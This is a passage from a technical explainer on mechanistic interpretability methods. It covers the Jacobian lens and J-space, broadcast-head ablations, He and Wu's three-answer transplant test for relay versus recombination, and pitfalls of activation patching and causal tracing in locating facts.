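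The main difficulty with path patching is the number of possible paths. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and 36 MLP layers, which gives nearly 700,000 pairs in which one component can feed another, even without separating token positions. Path patching therefore works best for checking a few candidates, and a different method is needed when hundreds of components read the signal.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, studies signals of this kind, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream affects the model's later output, averaged over many texts. For each layer l, the researchers compute a matrix

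J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that describes how a tiny change in h(l, t) would change h_final(t′). The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one context.

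To read an activation h, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l)h))

The remaining operations are the model's own final steps. The function norm is its normalisation, W is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

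For a single word, the lens is close to a linear probe. If u is the word's row in W, its score before normalisation is

u·(Jh) = (Jᵀu)·h

so Jᵀu plays the part of the probe weights w. Unlike ordinary probe weights, it comes from the model's own derivatives and needs no labelled examples. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and uses u·h, which assumes that a word has the same direction in every layer. Suppose u = (1, 0), h = (0, 4), and J adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The logit lens gives 0, while the Jacobian lens gives 2, because later layers will turn part of the second coordinate into evidence for the word.

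The average in J combines effects at the same token position (t′ = t), which travel only through the layers, with effects at later positions, which attention has to carry. Gurnee and colleagues' main results held when they restricted J to either route and when they kept the attention weights fixed. You therefore can't tell from a word in the readout how its signal will reach the output.

There are more words in the vocabulary than coordinates in the stream, so almost any activation can be written as a combination of word directions. The J-space includes only the points that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can produce with positive weights. The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, about that many directions improve the reconstruction of a typical activation more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% more of the variance than the same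 number of random directions, so most of what the stream contains lies outside the J-space.

Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than twenty-five ideas, because many word directions can express a single idea, such as "animals". When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readouts from a single layer contained only one or two of the words read so far, and pooling the middle layers raised this to only about six. When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the readouts within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet.

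These readouts can stay the same over many tokens and then change abruptly. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after only one colour had appeared. The residual stream at one token doesn't flow into the next, so a readout that lasts across tokens requires either repeated copying by attention or repeated computation.

### Evidence for many readers

To test whether later components respond to these directions, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions to the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output:

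gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(r)‖

Here v is the direction of interest, r is a random direction of the same length, and ‖ ‖ is vector length. The gain of word directions was near 1 in roughly the first third of the network, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. The directions that single neurons in the preceding layer write to had a gain near 1 throughout.

Gain doesn't measure how many neurons read a direction, since one very responsive neuron could produce a large output. The MLP also received v alone, without the rest of the stream, so its response in real use may differ. To measure the number of readers more directly, the researchers searched for the direction that best matched each neuron's weights, in a pool with equal numbers of word directions and neuron directions. A word direction was the best match for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and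 60% to 65% in the middle layers, compared with 50% expected by chance. The middle-layer result supports the claim that many neurons read word directions, but the effect is much smaller than the tenfold gain. Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), mentions a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network, but this refers to the number of connections, not to gain.

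Part of the high gain may come from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on later computation, so later components should respond to them more than to random directions. But the lens selects directions the same way in the early layers, where the gain is near 1, so the selection method alone can't explain the whole pattern.

In a behavioural test, the researchers swapped the residual stream's components along the "France" and "China" directions at every token of prompts about France, across a band of middle layers. The model then gave the capital, language and continent of China. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none.

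Anthropic treats the country result as evidence against the model having a separate copy of the country's representation for each kind of question, because with separate copies, one edit could have changed only one answer. That follows only if each copy has its own direction. The edit covered every token and many layers, so it would also have changed separate copies that share a direction. The experiment is good evidence that different computations use a common code, but it doesn't establish that they use the same copy.

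Another experiment blocks a direction instead of a component. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying China from a description before answering a question about the country. They built a probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original values throughout the network, the success rate fell to 6%.

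Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space. Later components had apparently used the remainder to write the new concept into the J-space, and holding the J-space fixed prevented this. The result also shows that most of a probe's direction can lie outside the part of the stream through which the concept influences the answer.

Even a signal that many components can read doesn't affect every task. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced its internal "Spanish" signal with "French". The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passages in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks. The test used only eight passages, but the difference between tasks was large.

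### Ablating the broadcast heads

MLPs read a signal at the token where it already is. To find the heads that carry J-space signals to other tokens, Gurnee and colleagues examined the matrix with which each head transforms what it copies. They looked for heads that amplify word directions and keep them distinguishable, so that the direction for "spider" still resembles the original "spider" direction more than those of other words after the head copies it. They called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads". As a check, they rotated all the word directions together, which keeps the angles between them but changes their relation to the model's weights. The best heads for the rotated directions were much weaker on both measures.

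They then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero at every token. For comparison, they did the same to random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. In one test, they added a word direction to the activations while the model read the user's message, and later asked it to name the injected thought.

| Measure | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original top 25 readout words that remain, in the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
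| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting the injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | No drop |

The random control matters most for the readouts, because removing any heads in these layers disturbs them. Ablating random heads already removes 14 of every 100 words, and ablating the broadcast heads removes another 19. Most of the readout survives without the broadcast heads, so other heads must also carry such signals, or the model must compute many of them where they appear.

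The injection result is more specific. The concept enters at the user's tokens and the model reports it at a later token, so something must move the information, and the broadcast heads are evidently important for this. (A later section examines how a model detects the injection.) General damage is an unlikely explanation because next-token predictions changed little. The researchers also selected the heads by their weights rather than their effect on behaviour, which avoids the selection problem in Palit and colleagues' double dissociation.

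These directions seem to carry mainly content, because they align strongly with the attention weights that determine what a head copies and less strongly with the query and key weights that determine where it attends. A complete account of the transfer must therefore include signals that the lens may not display.

### Readers and writers

The ablation shows that later readings depend on a small group of heads, but it doesn't identify the component that first produced the signal. A contribution score would count the copy a broadcast head writes as that head's contribution, even though the signal came from a component at or before the token the head copied from.

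Gurnee and colleagues can read what is in the J-space and test what depends on it, but they acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism that puts a representation there. In one experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The question evidently brought the count into the J-space. But they made the swap at every position, so the result can't show whether the twenty readings were copies of one count or twenty separate estimates.

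The MLP weights narrow the search only a little. Neurons whose output matches J-space directions are most common in the later middle layers, but the weights don't show which of these neurons wrote the signal on a given prompt. To find which components put a particular word in a readout, a researcher could use the word's direction as a probe, split the probe's score by component, and test the largest contributors with path patching.

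The lens is also limited to directions for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't interpret some readouts. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, perhaps because the early layers contain no such representations, or because the average derivative is a poor guide so far from the output. The signal may therefore have begun before the first layer with a clear readout.

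### Comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain has many specialised processors, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neural version of the theory, consider the J-space a close functional parallel to this workspace, since it has limited capacity and serves many different computations. Anthropic invited the commentary, and they exchanged drafts with its researchers while writing it.

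The theory predicts that the brain's workspace uses dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the stream. Claude's version therefore has few active directions, but they are distributed over many units. Signals in the brain's workspace also circulate in loops, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache add that a capacity of 25 may be an artefact of describing the contents with single words, because several words can refer to one object or scene.

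In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly once it is strong enough. Dehaene and Naccache initially found no evidence of this in the model, so Gurnee and colleagues tested it by blending the embeddings of two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that processing changes at about the depth where the lens starts to give clear readouts. Dehaene and Naccache still do not consider sudden entry fully demonstrated.

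Their exchange with Anthropic also led to a test of how information travels along the sequence. The test used word sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This would fit the J-space having a role in carrying information across tokens, although the commentary gives no figures.

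The lens's code is public, so researchers outside Anthropic can test it on open models. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he is persuaded that models have a shared space for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to it. He is less convinced by the part of the paper about the space's detailed structure, which includes the broadcast evidence. He suspects that some of these details have other explanations or don't hold in other models. He also expects exceptions to the shared representation. If only one circuit writes a concept and only one other circuit reads it, the two may use a private direction, which the lens would miss but an ordinary probe could still find.

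## Telling a module that computes from one that passes a result on

The J-space experiments suggest that many components read the same signal, but each may do a lot of computation with it or almost none. The same uncertainty arises between modules, meaning any parts of a system that receive messages from other parts, such as blocks of layers or even separate models. Suppose one module sends a message to another, and the receiver answers correctly unless a researcher cuts the connection. The sender may have worked out the whole answer for the receiver to repeat, or it may have supplied one fact that the receiver combined with other information it had.

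*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) calls it relay when the receiving module repeats a finished answer, and recombination when it combines a message with information it already has. In the paper's example, the source module has records of who holds each object, and the receiver has records of where each person is. Jeff holds the football and is in the room, so the network outputs "room" for the question "Where is the football?" Under recombination, the source sends "Jeff" and the receiver looks up where Jeff is. Under relay, the source has also obtained Jeff's location and sends "room".

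### What the usual tests leave open

Both kinds of network answer correctly, and both fail without the channel, because the receiver loses either the answer it would relay or the name it would look up. Probing the message might not distinguish them either, because the message could contain both "Jeff" and "room" while the receiver uses only one.

Activation patching seems more promising, but its result depends on the donor, the input that supplies the replacement activation. Researchers often choose a donor that differs from the recipient input in a single fact. For example, Bill might be in the hospital in both inputs but hold the football only in the donor. If the question is where the football is, both kinds of network answer "hospital" after the patch. A relaying network passes on the donor's answer, while a recombining network receives "Bill" and looks up his location.

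The same problem arises when separate models exchange internal activations instead of text. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested two agents built on Qwen3-4B on 100 school maths problems. Compared with no message, the sender's message lowered accuracy by 1.00 percentage point, and a message from a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points. The small overall drop therefore combined a 6.17-point loss with a 5.17-point gain from the right content. This comparison shows that the content matters, but not whether the receiver copied the sender's conclusion or reasoned from it.

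Sometimes the task itself shows whether a module computes a result or passes it on. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a slot number and another agent a table of ten slots and their codes. The first agent had to name the code for its slot. It was always right when messages went in both directions. When the agents exchanged messages only once, just before the answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, about as often as with no message (9.8%).

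If the other agent had been sending its whole table, one exchange would have been enough. The other agent must therefore have used the slot number to select a code, which the answering agent only had to pass on. The researchers had trained the channel to carry slot numbers and codes, so the agents didn't develop this division of labour themselves.

### The three-answer transplant

When either module could have done the work, the researcher needs a donor for which relay and recombination predict different answers. He and Wu therefore change the receiver's facts as well as the source's. The recipient input is the same as before, with Jeff and the football in the room and Bill in the hospital. In the donor input, it is Bill who has the football, and his location is the kitchen. They run the network on the recipient input, replace the source's message with the one from the donor run, and let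 the rest of the network respond. The possible answers are:

- "room", if the receiver ignores the message
- "kitchen", if it relays the donor's answer
- "hospital", if it takes "Bill" from the message and looks him up in its own records

"Hospital", which He and Wu call the hybrid answer, is correct for neither input, so a network is unlikely to produce it without combining the two. They chose the test cases from the written facts alone, before seeing any outputs, and kept only those where the three answers differ.

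In an earlier experiment that also gave each explanation its own answer, Variengien and Winsor (2023, *Look Before You Leap*) patched the residual stream at the last token between prompts with different stories and questions. The hybrid answer is the one that answers the donor's question from the recipient's story. For example, if the donor's question asks for the city and the recipient's story is about Bob in Paris, the hybrid answer is "Paris", even though the recipient's own question asks for something else. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, patching at layers 15 to 16 gave the hybrid answer, and patching after layer 27 gave the donor's answer. The hybrid answer reached at least 70% of the normal probability of a correct answer in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. Because patching the same token can give all three results at different layers, a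 finding of relay or recombination applies only to the layer and token patched.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a similar design to distinguish a finished answer from a pointer to where the answer is. Llama-3-70B-Instruct read stories about characters who fill containers with drinks. In one pair, the answer to the recipient story was "coffee" and the answer to the donor story was "tea", the first drink in the donor story. Patching the donor's last-token activation into the recipient at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the recipient story. Patching it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". The last-token activation therefore held a pointer to the first drink in the earlier layers and the drink itself in the later ones.

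In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) worked out which answer each of three retrieval mechanisms would produce after an activation swap, and counted any other answer as "mixed". One of the predicted answers was also the donor's answer, so they needed a further experiment to tell whether the activation carried a pointer to that word or the word itself. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares the results of such swaps with the predictions of an explicit model of the computation.

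He and Wu credit all four designs and add a calibration on networks whose computation they knew in advance. In their relay networks, the part that produces the answer sees only the source's message, so the source has to compute the answer. In their recombination networks, the source sends information about the person, and the receiver uses it to search its own records. They trained two networks of each kind and tested each on 1,024 cases. After the transplant, the relay networks always gave the donor's answer and the recombination networks always gave the hybrid answer, so the test was correct in all 4,096 cases. These networks are simpler than models that learn how to divide the computation, but they show that the test can give either result.

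### Models that learned how to divide the work

He and Wu's main subject is AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters whose modules communicate only through a shared channel. One module reads records of who holds what, another reads records of who is where, and two others have no records. To produce each token of the answer, the modules go through four rounds. In each round, the modules with records search them, and every module updates its state and writes a message. The channel then broadcasts a weighted mixture of the messages to all modules, which affects the next search:

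query = Q(module's state, broadcast, question and answer so far)

Here Q is a learned function, and the query is the vector a module uses to search its records. The part of the model that writes the answer cannot directly access the channel. He and Wu supervised only the final answers, so the model had to learn what to put in the messages.

Four such models correctly answered 98% of new questions that need both kinds of record. Cutting the channel lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one kind. After the transplant, they gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97%), compared with 0.4% before.

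The source in these models can't read the records that contain the answer, so this result is less surprising than it looks. He and Wu therefore trained four more models in which the source could read both kinds of record and could have sent a finished answer. These models also gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases.

One experiment produced a relay by training two models that differed only in their training data. In both models, the source could read all the records. For one model, the receiver's records of the answer were randomised during training, so that only the source could work it out. The control model was trained on intact records, and both were tested on intact records.

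| System | Correct with channel (%) | Correct without channel (%) | Donor's answer after transplant (%) | Hybrid answer after transplant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks built to relay | 100 | 4.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Networks built to recombine | 100 | 25.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Four main AFGW models | 97.9 | 23.8 | 1.0 | 97.2 |
| Model trained to relay | 99.8 | 8.8 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Its control | 100 | 23.6 | 0 | 100 |

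On a separate set of 512 questions, an ordinary patch moved both the model trained to relay and its control to the donor's answer every time, so it could not distinguish them. The relays in the table keep less accuracy without the channel, but lower accuracy does not reliably identify a relay. He and Wu trained another model with the receiver's records randomised on only a quarter of the relevant examples. That model kept 20.5% accuracy without the channel, almost the same as the 21.1% of one main model, yet it relayed in 482 of 512 cases.

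They also checked the conclusions without a transplant, by changing one module's records during testing. In the model trained to relay, the answer followed changes to the source's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and never followed changes to the receiver's records. In the control, the answer followed changes to the receiver's records in all 1,171 trials.

Two models with a different design hardly used their broadcast. A single module read all the records, so it could answer every question alone. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers.

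### How the message acts inside the receiver

A hybrid answer shows that the receiver used the message, but not how. In AFGW, the message could redirect the receiver's search from Jeff's record to Bill's, or it could change the receiver's state directly. To distinguish these possibilities, He and Wu intervened on the receiver's queries in the last round.

Restoration keeps the transplanted message but gives the receiver its original queries. This brought back the original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installation does the reverse, keeping the original message but giving the receiver the queries that the transplant had produced. This reproduced the transplant's answer, also in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In the football example, the results look like this:

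| | Original queries | Queries from the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | room | hospital |
| Transplanted message | room | hospital |

The answer depends on the queries regardless of which message is present. Either the restoration test or the installation test alone could mislead. If the answer changed only when both the message and the queries changed, restoration would succeed but installation would fail. If changing either one were enough, the results would be reversed.

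Two controls make it unlikely that the new queries merely disturbed the search and found Bill's record by luck. Random changes to the queries, as large as those made by restoration, preserved 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect. He and Wu also used a second donor, in which a third person, Cara, holds the football. Installing only the queries from that transplant gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 before. In the model trained to relay, where the message shouldn't act through the receiver's search, restoration reversed none of the 511 changed answers.

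AFGW's design favours this mechanism, because the part that writes the answer directly receives what the receiver retrieved. In four models that He and Wu trained without this connection, restoration and installation over the last three rounds still both succeeded in at least 98.8% of changed cases. But in a subset of 547 changed answers, restoring only the last round's queries reversed 487, while restoring the queries in all three rounds reversed 546. Testing only the last round would have underestimated the role of retrieval.

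### A channel that looks unnecessary

To test a channel that another route can replace, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two modules with records, then trained two models with the shared channel set to zero on half of the examples. Zeroing the channel after training reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. The models therefore used the channel's content when it was available, even though they could manage without it.

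The type of ablation also mattered. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input, instead of with zeros, reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84. These models had learned to handle an empty channel but not a misleading broadcast.

Even the transplant may understate how much the models use the channel, because the direct connection still brings the original information. Restoring the receiver's queries can't show which route carried the content, because both routes act through the same search. When He and Wu transplanted messages through the direct connection only, restoring the queries still reversed 419 of 420 changed answers. To divide the effect between the routes, a researcher has to transplant through each one separately.

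### The test in a pretrained transformer

He and Wu also ran the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer. The model first answers a question about ownership with a name. The next user turn gives a table of names and locker codes and asks for that person's code. The name token carries the message, and the model has to look the name up in the table.

Replacing the layer-4 residual stream at the name token raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, while the number of donor answers rose only from 5 to 11. The researchers then restored or installed the answer position's attention weights in layers 20 to 27, instead of AFGW's queries. Both interventions succeeded for 70 of the 72 answers that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random weights that differed by the same amount.

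The result supports recombination at this point in the model, but 56 of the 128 answers didn't change. Other routes probably carry the name too. When He and Wu replaced the name token's keys and values with averages in every layer, the number of correct answers fell only from 100 to 69 out of 128.

This was the only pretrained model in the study, and the researchers designed the task so that they knew which token carried the message. In most models, finding the message and the place where the receiver reads it would be much of the work. The strongest results come from small models built for the test, in worlds of four objects, four people and four places, although the mechanism also held in worlds twice that size. The test also needs a task with three distinct answers. Such tasks are easy to build from invented facts, but a judgement such as whether a text is toxic has no obvious hybrid answer.

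The design needs another change when the knowledge is stored in the model's weights. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention heads might bring either "basketball" or Jordan's identity to the last token. Swapping in Tiger Woods doesn't distinguish these, because the weights store the same facts about Woods in both runs and the model would answer "golf" whether the heads bring the sport or the identity.

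A researcher could instead use a donor with a different question, such as "Tiger Woods was born in the state of", and transplant what the heads copy from "Woods" to the last token. If the heads copy a finished answer, the model should answer "California". If they copy Woods's identity and a later MLP retrieves the fact, it should answer "golf". The answer could also be "golf" if the heads copied several facts about Woods at once. Restoring the MLP's original output would help distinguish these two explanations, because "golf" should then disappear only if the MLP had retrieved it.

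### Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

Some language models replace an MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks from which a router selects a few for each token. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, write the output of such a layer as

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where x is the input that all the experts share, each E is the output of one selected expert, and each g is the weight that the router gives it. He and Wu suggest experts as a possible use of their test but did not try it.

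The sender and receiver would have to be in different layers, because experts in the same layer all receive the same input x and can't receive each other's output. The message would be one expert's term, gE(x), at a particular token. A researcher would replace that term and leave the others unchanged.

Experts also lack the private records that AFGW's modules have. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) find in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. An expert's weights are the same in the donor and recipient runs, so the two inputs would have to contain different questions, as in the Tiger Woods example.

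A transplanted message also changes the input to later layers, so their routers may select different experts. The researcher would need one run in which the routers select experts as usual and another that holds their original selections and weights fixed. Comparing the two would show whether the message acts by changing which experts are used or by changing what the same experts compute.

Finally, other experts may hide the effect. OLMoE-1B-7B activates eight of its 64 experts per layer for each token. In the layers between 0 and 9 that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of those eight raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. Replacing one expert's output there might change nothing even if later layers use it. The researcher could transplant the outputs of all eight together, but the result would describe the whole layer rather than any one expert.

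## Locating a computation by patching and editing

When researchers don't know which site carries a signal, they usually patch one site after another and record which patches change the answer. The results depend on the direction of the patch, the input that supplies the replacement, the measure of the effect and the size of the site.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

A patch can break or restore a behaviour, depending on its direction. Researchers call the run on the original prompt the clean run and the run on an altered prompt the corrupted run. Here the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in".

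Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests necessity. If the answer breaks, the model needed the original activation. Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the answer returns, that activation was enough to restore it while everything else stayed corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that neither result implies the other, using an example with three components in which C controls the output and depends on A and B.

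| Method | Components found if C needs both A and B | Components found if C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a clean run | A, B and C | C |
| Restoring a corrupted run | C | A, B and C |

Suppose components A and B both feed into C. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still supplies the signal. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss A and B and report a localised process.

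A component can also be sufficient to restore the answer without doing most of the computation. In another toy example from the same guide, a first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". Corrupting shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. But restoring only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because its clean output already includes the effect of the head. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always restores the answer, however many components produced it. Sufficiency therefore shows that the information passes through a site, but the process that produced it may be spread over all the earlier layers.

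### Which input to patch from

Patching reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For the Colosseum prompt, a donor prompt about the Louvre reveals components that respond to the landmark, an Italian translation reveals those that respond to the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" reveals those that respond to which fact the model has to retrieve. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses a component that only ensures that the answer is a country, because that component behaves the same way in both prompts.

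Which word is altered can matter as much as the choice of topic. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name and missed most of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they changed the first mention of each name, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using small differences between prompts to explore and a wide range of differences to confirm a proposed circuit. The confirming test is to corrupt everything outside the circuit at once and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

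### How to measure the effect

A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". It is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 2 counts as 2 whatever the other components do. The effect of the same component on probability depends on the starting point. In a choice between two answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

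Accuracy is especially misleading when many components contribute. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit difference, which is −5 in the corrupted run. Restoring any one of them raises it only to −4, so the answer is still wrong, and none of the components appears to matter when judged by accuracy.

Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested for two such heads in the name-completion task. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They detected only one of the two heads using probability, but both using the logit difference. However, a patch that simply damages the model may lower the logit of the wrong answer, which can make the logit difference look like a restoration. Checking each logit separately shows whether this has happened.

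To trace a probe reading instead of an answer, a researcher can use the probe score as the measure.

### How large a site to patch

A site can be the whole residual stream at one layer and token, the output of one component, a single neuron, or one path between two components. The usual advice is to start with large sites, which are less likely to miss an effect, and then narrow the search to find where the effect arises. If several layers share a computation, patching them one at a time may have little effect, while patching them together has a clear effect that can't be attributed to any one layer.

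### The dispute over factual recall

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate where GPT models store facts. The method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restores clean activations one place at a time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. Noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers recovers part of it.

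MLP effects, averaged over many facts, were largest in early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues used this result to design ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. For example, it can make a model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that these layers store the facts.

The peak in the tracing results is partly a product of the method. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing the subject with a similar one, such as another landmark, produced almost none. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never normally reaches. In the name-completion task, the heads that copy the correct name usually give it 0.58 of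 their attention. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), whereas replacing a name preserved their normal pattern. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave a more concentrated result than noise.

Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak, which was weak when layers were restored singly. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may perform a computation together that none can perform alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, a peak for a ten-layer window doesn't show that the process is concentrated in the layer at its centre.

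The importance of the subject's last token depended on the measure. With token replacement, the total effect there was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise instead of token replacement, the logit-difference ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect.

### Does tracing predict where to edit?

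Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the original probability returned when they restored a window of five MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers and measured

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

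where p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98 = 0.97.

Tracing effects barely predicted rewrite scores, though layers with larger effects should have higher scores if edits work best where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing effects alone explained 1.6% of the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding tracing effects raised that only to 94.8%.

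These figures need some caution because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's failure. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to produce the right answer despite a noisy subject. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with a different localisation method.

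Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing address different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing tests where activations carry a fact during a run, which can differ from where a change to the weights most easily alters the output, because later contributions add to earlier ones. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Spain". An edit in layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Sweden" can raise it above "Spain" without changing the stored fact.

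This reply is convincing, and it means that ROME's success doesn't confirm the tracing result, because an edit can work well at a layer that plays little part in storing the original fact.

### Comparing an edit with the best edits elsewhere

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines how much a successful edit can show about where a computation happens. The experiment uses Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method trained a truthfulness probe on each head, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered them along the difference between their average activations for truthful and false answers.

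Steering these heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Steering 16 random heads in the same way worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

The researchers then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small addition to the model to favour truthful answers over false ones. The addition could write only through the chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, it worked about as well as training with access to all heads. The trained edits were often just as good at the same random sets of heads that had failed before.

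The earlier comparison was misleading because it used the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edits. When a head's probe is inaccurate, its steering direction is also noisy, so the edit may fail even if the head could control the behaviour. The selected heads kept a slight advantage in a multiple-choice test, which measures the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than what it writes.

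Editing single heads gave the same result. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five could each be edited alone to the same effect as training the whole set, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If a researcher had tested only one of these five, the edit's success would have looked like proof that truthfulness was localised in that head.

Each of these single-head edits writes through one head, but its strength depends on a weighted sum of the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so it may use information that the chosen head doesn't have. This is another reason why an edit can succeed at a head that doesn't encode the property, and why a successful edit doesn't establish where the property is encoded.

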